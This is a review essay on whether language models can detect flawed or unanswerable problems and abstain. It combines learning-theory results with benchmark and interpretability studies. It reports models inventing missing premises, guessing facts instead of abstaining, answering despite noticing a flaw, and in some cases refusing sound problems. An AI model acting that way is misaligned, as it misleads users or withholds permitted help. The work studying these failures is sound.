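Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting errors is possible for exactly those lists on which a learner can eventually name the target. A learner that can name the target can compare the model's outputs with it, checking more strings at each step. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can test each language on the list as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any language that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually rejects any that contains strings outside it. The learner names the first language that passes both tests.

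### Requiring the full range of valid answers

The generator that sticks to positive numbers never produces a valid negative number. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) require breadth, which means the model must eventually be able to produce every valid string it has not seen. They prove that for most collections of languages, a large class of models cannot do this without errors. The class includes models that produce text one word or word fragment at a time, as chatbots do.

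In the example with integers, the opponent can use almost the same strategy as before. While she reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, the model must eventually stop being able to produce −1, because −1 would be an error if the target were the integers from 0 up. She then reveals −1 and waits until the model can no longer produce −2. If this continues forever, the target is the set of all integers, but the model has infinitely often been unable to produce some valid number.

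Kalai and colleagues' inequality also requires breadth, through δ. Suppose the numbers come from a finite range and 30% of the training examples are negative. A generator that gives every positive number a probability above 1/|E| and never produces a negative one yields a judge that rejects every negative number. The judge wrongly rejects 30% of the valid half of the test, so its error rate is 15%. But δ is 30%, because the accepted numbers make up all of the generator's output and only 70% of the training examples. Twice 15% minus 30% is zero, so the inequality doesn't rule out a generator that makes no errors.

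A generator can achieve partial breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues report that for every countable list, some generator eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the target. No generator can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to output strings that the opponent has already revealed, and these can make up the other half.

### What labelled errors add

Detection becomes much easier if the opponent must eventually reveal every integer and label it valid or invalid. The detector reports errors as soon as a number that the model can output is labelled invalid, and reports no errors until then. If the target is the integers from −3 up, −4 is eventually labelled invalid, and the detector is right from then on. If the target is all integers, no number is labelled invalid, and the detector is right from the start. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this method works for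 every countable list. An invalid number that the model can output proves that it makes errors, but the detector never gets proof that there are none.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that labels also make breadth possible. The learner can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far, because every wrong language before the target eventually conflicts with a label.

Some feedback lies between correct examples and full labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one string in each pair is valid, but not which. If two possible targets have no strings in common, one valid example is enough to tell them apart. But a pair made of one string from each target fits both, so no number of such pairs can tell them apart.

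Such pairs can be better than single examples if the data contain mistakes. Suppose every string except one is valid. With a single mistaken example, the opponent could show the learner every string no matter which one is invalid, and the learner would find out nothing. Every correct pair contains the invalid string, so the learner can recognize it as the one that keeps recurring, even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

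These results suggest that training a model to abstain requires data that includes mistakes labeled as such, as well as correct text. The label "unsolvable" is especially informative because it marks every proposed solution to a problem as wrong. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that training only on solvable problems can make a model much worse at detecting unsolvable ones.

However, the theorem requires that every string eventually gets a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong. They also say their result explains why human feedback has been indispensable in training language models. The theorem supports this only loosely, because people can label only a tiny share of all possible mistakes, and a model has to generalize from those.

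### Learners that never err

The detector may change its report many times before it settles. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a stricter standard. They call a learning method reliable if the program it produces answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is never wrong when it answers yes or no. Since a program that always abstains would qualify, they also require that, with high probability, it abstains on only a small share of cases. Their method keeps every rule that fits the examples and answers yes or no only when all of them agree.

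In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an opponent chooses the questions. The learner is given the right answer each time it abstains, but it must abstain only a limited number of times, and this limit can be low. For example, suppose a coffee, a tea and a cake cost 9 together and the coffee costs 3. The learner can work out that a tea and a cake cost 6 together, but it must abstain if asked for the price of the cake alone. Each abstention gives it a new equation, so with three unknown prices it abstains at most three times.

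The limit can also be very large. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example that works like a lock with a secret code of n binary digits. The learner sees one code at a time and must say whether it opens the lock. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong, which reveals the code, so it makes at most one mistake. A learner that must never err cannot answer "no" to a new code, because that code might be the right one. Each abstention rules out only one code, so it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for a code of 20 digits.

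For this lock, allowing one mistake removes the need to abstain. Sayedi and colleagues showed that it also helps a lot in general. With a million possible rules, a learner that never errs may have to abstain 999,999 times, while one that is allowed a single mistake has to abstain only about 1,400 times.

A slightly simpler method needs at most 2,000. For each question, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer. If fewer than 1,000 rules disagree with the majority, it gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and from then on the learner abstains whenever they disagree, which can happen fewer than 1,000 times. If at least 1,000 rules disagree with the majority, it abstains, and the right answer then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

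Choosing the questions at random instead of letting an opponent pick them doesn't always make learning easier. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully in Rivest and Sloan's sense. If the hidden rectangle is tiny, all the examples will probably lie outside it. Any new point could then be inside a small rectangle that fits between the examples, so the learner has to abstain. An ordinary learner would answer "outside" and almost always be right.

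### Which assumptions decide the outcome

In the example with integers, the results differ as follows:

| What the learner must do | With correct examples only | With every integer labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Produce new valid numbers | Possible | Possible |
| Become able to produce every valid number and no others | Impossible | Possible |
| Determine whether a model that can output any integer makes errors | Impossible | Possible |

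The theorems that seemed to conflict are therefore about different tasks. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, producing strings is easier than detecting errors from correct examples because the strings only have to be new and valid. Kalai and colleagues' bound is strong only if the model also matches the training text, which requires breadth. Their judge also has an easier task than Karbasi and colleagues' detector, because it only has to do well on average against random errors, while the detector must catch every error.

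The first stage of training a language model requires breadth but uses text that rarely marks what is false. Later training can relax that requirement by rewarding abstention, and it can add the missing labels. But "possible" in the table means only that the learner eventually succeeds, however many examples it needs, and the lock example shows how large that number can be for a learner that must never err.

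## Whether larger models and longer reasoning recognize flawed problems better

These theorems concern what a learner can eventually achieve, so they don't predict how quickly real models improve. Larger models, and models that reason for longer, usually solve more mathematics problems, but Son and colleagues and *AbstentionBench* both concluded that they mostly don't notice more flawed ones. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, and some newer models are much better at noticing flawed problems.

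### Flawed problems from real submissions

Son and colleagues asked mathematicians and students to write new problems for their test, Soohak. It includes 340 hard problems, aimed at graduate level and above, and 99 flawed ones. The flawed problems come from submissions that reviewers had rejected as ill-posed, not from deliberate traps, so most of their writers had presumably missed the flaw.

A model gets credit on a flawed problem only if it diagnoses the flaw. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics, such as "I can't help with that," counts as wrong.

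Eleven models tried each problem three times. The table gives the results for eight of them.

| Model | Hard problems solved, average | Flaws recognized, average | Flaws recognized in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.4% | 35.4% | 47.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
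| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

GLM-5 recognized the most flaws but solved only about a third as many hard problems as Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-235B solved nearly as many hard problems as GLM-5 but recognized a flaw in only 8 of its 297 replies. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between recognizing flaws and solving hard problems is about 0.35, where 1 would mean that both skills rank the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. With so few models, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance.

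The table understates how well GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B solve problems compared with the other models, because about two thirds of the hard problems were added to the test only after both of these models had failed to solve them.

GLM-5 recognized 73 of the 99 flaws (74%) at least once in three tries, and on those 73 problems it succeeded in about two tries out of three. Its average for a single try was 49.5%, which is what someone who asks only once can expect. The three-try figure would also have been 49.5% if GLM-5 had either always or never recognized a given flaw, and 87% if it had recognized every flaw with the same probability, independently on each try. The actual figure is between these two, so many of GLM-5's failures were on flaws that it could sometimes find.

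Counting the best of three tries also rewards false alarms. A model that claimed to see a flaw in a random third of all problems on each try would get about 70% of the flawed problems "right" at least once in three tries. Soohak has no matching set of valid problems that would reveal this, and its scores on the hard problems don't separate false alarms from other wrong answers.

It is also unclear what a good score on the flawed problems would be, because Son and colleagues tested people only on well-posed ones. Five teams, ranging from former olympiad contestants to researchers, worked on 79 of those.

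### Six reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and its researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. They distinguish six reasons for abstaining:

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? |
| The question assumes something false | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
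| The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| The answer depends on personal views | Is it better to live in a city or in the country? |
| The situation lacks a necessary detail | My dog needs 5 mg of a medicine per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
| The asker's meaning is unclear | When is Independence Day? |

These questions require different kinds of knowledge. To abstain on the chess champion question, a model has to account for the chance that its information is out of date, even though the question itself is sound. To abstain on the question about the dog's medicine, it has to identify the dog's weight as a missing detail that the dose depends on. Only the false assumption, the missing detail and the unclear meaning make a question ill-posed. An average over all six is a poor measure of how well a model handles any one of them.

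For mathematics and science, the researchers took questions from existing tests and deleted everything before the final sentence. "A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" This kind of gap is much easier to notice than the flaws in Soohak, which the people who wrote the problems had overlooked.

The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The datasets also contain answerable questions, but when models abstained, the question was usually unanswerable. Scores varied widely between datasets. Some models abstained on almost all of the questions in a set with unknowable answers, while some abstained on almost none of the medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

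### Larger models

*AbstentionBench* compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that they abstained almost equally often when averaged over all datasets, but this average can hide opposite trends. On school mathematics problems with missing information, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain more. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less, perhaps because they were more likely to remember the old answer.

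Son and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. They concluded that solving hard problems improves steadily with size but recognizing flaws does not. The figures below count a problem as a success if any of three tries succeeded.

| Model | Parameters | Hard problems solved | Flaws recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, first release | 0.6 billion | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 5.6% | 5.1% |
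| | 8 billion | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| | 14 billion | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| | 32 billion | 15.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3, later release | 4 billion | 8.2% | 24.2% |
| | 30 billion | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| | 235 billion | 15.0% | 5.1% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there are only 99 flawed problems. The standard error, which is how much a score would typically change with another set of 99 similar problems, is about five points for a score near 50% and about two points for a score near 5%. The drop from 11% to 5% among the smallest models could therefore be due to chance.

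The rise from 5% to 28% on flawed problems between 8 and 32 billion parameters is more than four times the standard error of the difference. Over the same range, scores on hard problems rose by only 6.5 points. So the first release doesn't support the claim that recognizing flaws fails to improve with scale, at least for models above a certain size.

In the later release, the score falls from 24% to 5% as the models get larger, and chance is an equally poor explanation for this drop. The largest model may sometimes have run out of space before finishing its answer, but that explains little of the drop. When Son and colleagues let it write five times as much text, its score rose from 15% to 22% on hard problems but only from 5% to 9% on flawed ones.

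A model's training therefore seems to matter more than its size. The later model with 4 billion parameters recognized 24 flaws, while the earlier one with 8 billion recognized 5. But all these models belong to the Qwen3 family, which did unusually badly on flawed problems, and five models in one release and three in the other are too few to establish a general rule.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning should help more with contradictions that appear only late in the work, like the one in the problem about the number 5694, than with missing premises. A missing premise is absent from the start, and a model that keeps reasoning has more opportunities to invent one.

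Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B more room to reason, first by raising its reasoning effort from medium to high, then by extending the limit from 16,384 to 81,920 tokens (words or pieces of words). Again, only one of three tries had to succeed.

| Setting | Hard problems solved | Flaws recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, 16,384 tokens | 18.5% | 60.6% |
| High effort, 16,384 tokens | 26.5% | 52.5% |
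| High effort, 81,920 tokens | 29.7% | 55.6% |

The gain on hard problems is too large to be due to chance, but how the researchers selected the problems may have exaggerated it. If they screened submissions with the model at medium effort, they removed many problems it could solve at that level and kept those that needed more effort.

The score on flawed problems fell by five points overall, with a standard error of about seven, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 9. These data don't show that longer reasoning makes GPT-OSS-120B worse at recognizing flaws, but they make it unlikely that recognition improved as much as solving, which rose by 11 points. Comparing the settings problem by problem would be more precise than comparing these totals.

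*AbstentionBench* examines the effect of training a model to reason separately from the effect of letting a trained model reason for longer. To measure the first, it compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve, and often made up the missing information.

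Two pairs are a small sample, and both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. The researchers found a similar effect in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Abstention fell in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The scoring view predicts this drop if the training includes few questions on which abstaining is right, and Peng and colleagues' models improved when their training included many such questions.

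To test whether longer reasoning helps, the researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made the model give a final answer. With more tokens, it solved more problems but did not abstain more often on school problems with missing text, and it abstained less often on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but the results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. The largest of these token limits is a quarter of the smallest limit in the GPT-OSS-120B test, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at much greater length.

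### Newer models on impossible mechanics problems

Most of these models are more than a year old. In September and October 2026, Yang and Wang tested much newer ones on mechanics rather than pure mathematics. Each of their 30 flawed problems is paired with a valid one that differs in one value or assumption. In one family of problems, the flawed version is about a turbine disk after a test at a speed that would have burst it. The valid versions show whether a model can do the mechanics and whether it also rejects valid problems.

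GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Among earlier Claude models, Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28.

The newer models rejected more flawed problems even among pairs whose valid version both the older and the newer model had solved, so better mechanics doesn't fully explain their improvement. In these pairs, Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected 13 flawed problems that Opus 4.8 missed, and missed one that Opus 4.8 rejected. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 9 that Sonnet 5 missed, and missed none that Sonnet 5 rejected.

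However, the gap between the Opus models nearly disappeared when the researchers reran the test about a day later. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs but now rejected only 12, against 9 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems, and neither the prompts nor the model's reported name had changed. Yang and Wang could not determine whether the company had altered the model or its behaviour varies that much. The gap between the Sonnet models remained, though a usage limit cut Sonnet 5's second run short. Yang and Wang had also chosen the problem types partly because they were hard for Sonnet 5, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

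Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between solving valid problems and rejecting flawed ones was 0.70, about twice the correlation for Soohak. But a model that solved more valid problems sometimes rejected far fewer flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

The valid twins showed that GPT-OSS-120B's rejections were poor evidence that it could detect flaws. It rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and each time the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rarely raised false alarms, and 275 of their 279 rejections named the actual flaw. A refusal like GPT-OSS-120B's earns no credit on Soohak, so the model's much better result there probably has a different explanation.

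The tests also differ in how they score replies that point out a flaw and then answer a corrected question. *AbstentionBench* counts such a reply as abstention, whereas Yang and Wang count it as a failure if the model marks the original problem as solved. *FlowEdit* even trains models to work out an answer for each consistent set of conditions. A model could therefore rank high on one test and low on another for the same behavior.

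We can't tell whether size or longer reasoning caused the improvement between model versions, because a new version usually also differs from the old one in its training, and Yang and Wang ran each model at only one level of effort. Their 30 pairs also come from just five families of problems. Still, their results show that some current models can reject nearly every problem with a certain kind of flaw without being warned that problems might be flawed.

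### Guessing at facts

More data exist on whether current models abstain when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience because scoring by accuracy alone encourages models to attempt every question, an objection Kalai and colleagues also raise. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools. The questions have answers, so a model only has to judge whether it knows them. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model would notice a contradiction in a mathematics problem.

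Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it cannot answer a question correctly. In the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out three weeks later with a rate of 59%, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only one model answered more questions correctly.

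The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Out of 1,000 questions, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 534 | 166 |
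| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 459 | 291 |

Carbon gives 100 more right answers than Argon and 25 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than 4 points, which corresponds to a confidence target below 80%. Above 80%, Argon is better. Neither the lower rate nor the higher accuracy is enough on its own to determine this.

A model with very little knowledge can also have a very low rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters and does not reason before answering.

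The rate can change a lot between models without a similar change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The company later removed easy and public questions and corrected unclear ones, so older rates are not directly comparable with newer ones. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were tested on the same version, and the newer model guessed more, with a rate of 59% compared with 50%.

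Longer reasoning seems to make little difference to questions of this kind. On the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 overall at high effort and 43 at a higher setting. Although longer reasoning can help a model with arithmetic, it usually cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

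## Whether models notice the flaw and answer anyway

A model that answers a flawed problem may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. The difference matters for training because teaching a model to spot flaws won't help if it already spots them. Scores based on final replies can't separate these cases, so researchers have examined what models write before their final answer and the models' hidden states, which are lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text. In this research, "noticing" means only that signs of the flaw appear in one of these places.

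### Interrupting models while they reason

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave flawed mathematics problems to five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came from the *Hallucination Tax* study, which made them by editing existing questions, for example by deleting a condition. One problem is to find (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with the definition of ⊗ removed. The models were told to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

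Models failed most often by returning repeatedly to the same gap until they reached the length limit (10,000 tokens in the main analysis), rather than by giving a false answer. The table shows results for three of the models on 284 flawed problems.

| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
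| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at natural breaks, such as the word "wait", and asked the models to answer immediately. The models correctly abstained at least once in more than half of the attempts that never finished, and in a notable share of those that ended with an invented answer. When asked at these breaks why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

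This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it has a flaw, and a long attempt with many breaks gives a model many chances to say "I don't know". In failed attempts, the models gave this reply at fewer of the breaks than in successful ones, and with less confidence. They may have briefly doubted that the problem was answerable, rather than concluded that it wasn't and answered anyway.

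The hidden states provide a second kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier of hidden states, on 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed problems. By the end of the reasoning, it classified more than 80% of new problems correctly for most of the models. When the probe then classified a problem as flawed, a program inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop if so. Correct abstentions rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the Llama-based model and from 47.2% to 75.3% in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on sound problems changed by less than three points in all five models.

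The warning was an important part of this. When the alarm cut the reasoning short without the warning, the Llama-based model abstained on just 26.1% of the flawed problems, and its rate of invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%.

### Flaws in problems that models can solve

A model might miss a flaw because the mathematics is too hard for it. To check this, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, paired 1,129 flawed problems with their sound originals. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the flawed version he donates three quarters of the rest, which leaves −$200. A language model graded the replies of 19 models, giving full credit for explaining the flaw and half credit for a vague or partial diagnosis.

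GPT-4o solved 86% of the originals but scored only 61% on the flawed versions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 89% and scored 27%. Counting only the flawed problems whose originals the model could solve raises these scores to just 62% and 28%, so a lack of mathematical skill explains very little of the failure. Reasoning models did better, and the best of them, Grok 3, scored 89%.

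When shown phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" in isolation, most of the general-purpose and reasoning models also recognized that the phrases make no sense. Adding the sentence "Please solve these problems with criticism" raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems from 44% to 67%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell by only about one point.

These results suggest that models often have the knowledge to recognize a flaw but don't use it unless something prompts them to check. They don't show that the models noticed the flaws while solving the problems. Some of the flaws are debatable. For example, Zaid could pay the missing $200 from his savings.

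### The gap between detection and abstention

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and abstaining separately. The detection rate is the share of flawed questions on which the model mentions in its written reasoning that something is missing or ambiguous. The abstention rate is the share on which it declines to answer in its final reply. A language model judged both, and people checked samples of its judgments. In 200 replies where the model abstained, its reasoning had always mentioned the flaw, so subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate gives the share of flawed questions on which the model noticed the flaw but didn't abstain.

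The flawed questions, which covered mathematics, science, history and medicine, all lacked necessary information. Gu and colleagues compared two untrained models with three attempts to improve them: ordinary reinforcement learning, an instruction to check first for missing information, and training to judge each question before solving it.

| Model | Method | Noticed and abstained | Noticed but didn't abstain | Didn't notice |
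|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| | Instruction to check | 52.7% | 3.8% | 43.5% |
| | Judging first | 88.5% | 0.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 5.8% | 30.6% |
| | Instruction to check | 65.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| | Judging first | 72.4% | 0.5% | 27.1% |

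Without any intervention, the DeepSeek model noticed the gap but did not abstain in about a third of its failures, and the Qwen model did the same in 40% of its failures. In the rest, the written reasoning never mentioned the gap, which suggests that models miss a flaw more often than they notice it and answer anyway.

Reinforcement learning narrowed but did not close the gap between detection and abstention. (The paper's text gives the Qwen model's detection rate after this training as 77.8%, not the 69.4% used here. The higher rate would leave a gap of about 14 points rather than 6.) The reward was 1 point for a right answer or for abstaining on a flawed question, 0 for any other answer, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. It depended only on the final reply, so a model that described the flaw and then invented a number scored the same as one that never noticed the flaw.

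The reward can favour answering even when a model thinks the question is probably flawed. Suppose a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly and thinks there is a 60% chance that the current question is flawed. Abstaining earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, while answering earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model should abstain only if it is at least 66% sure of the flaw. In some of the cases where models noticed a gap but answered anyway, answering may therefore have been reasonable under this reward.

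Before trying to solve the problem, the model must check what information the question gives and write either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. Gu and colleagues taught the models this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning that gave extra reward for following the format and for a final reply that matched the judgment. A small additional reward favoured shorter replies when the model failed to abstain on a flawed question.

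The gap nearly disappeared, partly because a model that writes "unanswerable" isn't allowed to continue. The abstention rate is therefore more informative than the gap. It rose to 88.5% in the DeepSeek model, which also detected many more flaws. The Qwen model detected flaws at almost the same rate as with the simple instruction to check, and nearly all of its remaining failures came from flaws it hadn't noticed.

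The method also made the models more likely to refuse sound questions. Their accuracy on these fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. Judging first is also poorly suited to contradictions that appear only during the solution, like the one in the altered problem about the number 5694.

A model that notices missing information can ask for it or give an answer that depends on it, and *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks both above a generic refusal. For example, a model asked for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 can answer w(10 − w), where w is the unknown length of one side. The paper also distinguishes models that silently invent a value from those that openly state an assumption.

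### Changing the decision inside the model

A model's output doesn't show which of its parts cause it to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these parts in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses questions with no known answer and questions paired with a text that lacks the necessary information, rather than mathematics problems.

Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest-scoring word that begins anything else. Whichever scored higher matched whether the model then abstained in 97.6% of cases. Each score is a sum of contributions from hundreds of components, so the researchers could adjust each component's contribution and find the components that most affected the comparison,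 which were about 5% of the total in the typical model. Those that favoured answering tended to act earlier in the computation than those that favoured abstaining.

The researchers then multiplied the output of the abstaining components by up to three. False answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components instead raised false answers to 41.8% and lowered false abstentions to 21.0%. Both changes mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, much as changing the penalty for wrong answers would. The results show that the components affect whether the model answers, but not that amplifying them makes it better at recognizing which questions to decline.

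Nguyen and colleagues argue that the push to answer builds up early and that the correction comes too late and is too weak. Even when they amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold, many false answers remained, whereas extreme amplification of the answering components removed nearly all false abstentions. But removing the answering components also made the models answer more often and made them worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, so those components must do more than push the models towards an answer.

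A small network trained on the components' contributions made better decisions than the models themselves. It reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12 points to 81%. This implies that false answers also fell, to roughly 25%. So the models compute some information about answerability that they don't fully use when they reply. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a single direction in the hidden states that separates answerable from unanswerable questions in several datasets. Researchers can use this direction to make a model abstain more or less often.

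### Whether probes detect flaws or traces of editing

Most of the flawed mathematics problems in these studies are edited versions of sound ones. A probe might respond to traces of the editing, such as an awkward sentence, rather than to the flaw. If so, its success would not show that the model had noticed the flaw.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random flawed question higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their probe reached 0.87 on the same edited problems that Liu and colleagues used, before the model had written a word. A classifier given only word counts reached 0.24, worse than guessing. This is probably because each flawed problem has an almost identical sound twin, so a classifier that learns one twin's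 label tends to wrongly give the other the same label.

Probes trained on one collection of flawed mathematics problems also worked on another, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.97 in six models, so word choice alone doesn't explain their success. But both collections consist of edited problems, and the probes could still be detecting traces of the editing, such as a quantity that appears in the problem but is never used.

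Flaws that arise naturally are a better test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used questions that people had asked on a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. On an older test, whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, probes of hidden states had scored 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words had scored 0.87. On the forum questions, where the sound and flawed questions came from the same source, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the classifier scored 0.59. Much of the earlier success was specific to the older test, though the hidden states still contained some information that the word-based classifier missed.

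Wagner also told two small models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama-3.1-8B, which had challenged none of the false assumptions without this instruction, challenged 74% of them with it, but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones. If these models had noticed the false assumptions and simply answered anyway, the instruction should have produced far fewer false alarms. When a probe selected which questions came with the instruction, Llama objected to 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones.

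However, giving an instruction can work at least as well as reading hidden states. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe trained on other kinds of question to decide when four models should abstain. The models then handled 52% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 32% to 43% when left alone. With a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary, they handled 58% to 66% correctly.

The flaws in Soohak's problems also arose naturally, and in much harder mathematics. But its scores depend on the final reply, so they can't show how many flaws a model noticed and then ignored.

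### Problems that are sound but too hard

A sound problem that is beyond a model's ability contains no flaw to notice, so a probe has to predict whether that particular model will fail.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of four reasoning models at the end of the question, before any reasoning. The classifiers predicted with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy whether the model would answer correctly. But the questions included school problems from GSM8K and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The models solved more than 90% of the first set and fewer than 10% of the second, so on these two sets a classifier could be right more than 90% of the time just by recognizing which test a question came from.

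Prediction is much less accurate within a single test. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report AUROC values between 0.64 and 0.85 for mathematics, averaged over three tests. With GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning effort rose from low to high, although the share of problems the model solved rose from 87% to 92%. The AUROC of a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden states retained some information that the simple probe couldn't extract. The hidden states were also a better guide to how hard people find a competition problem than to how often the model solves it.

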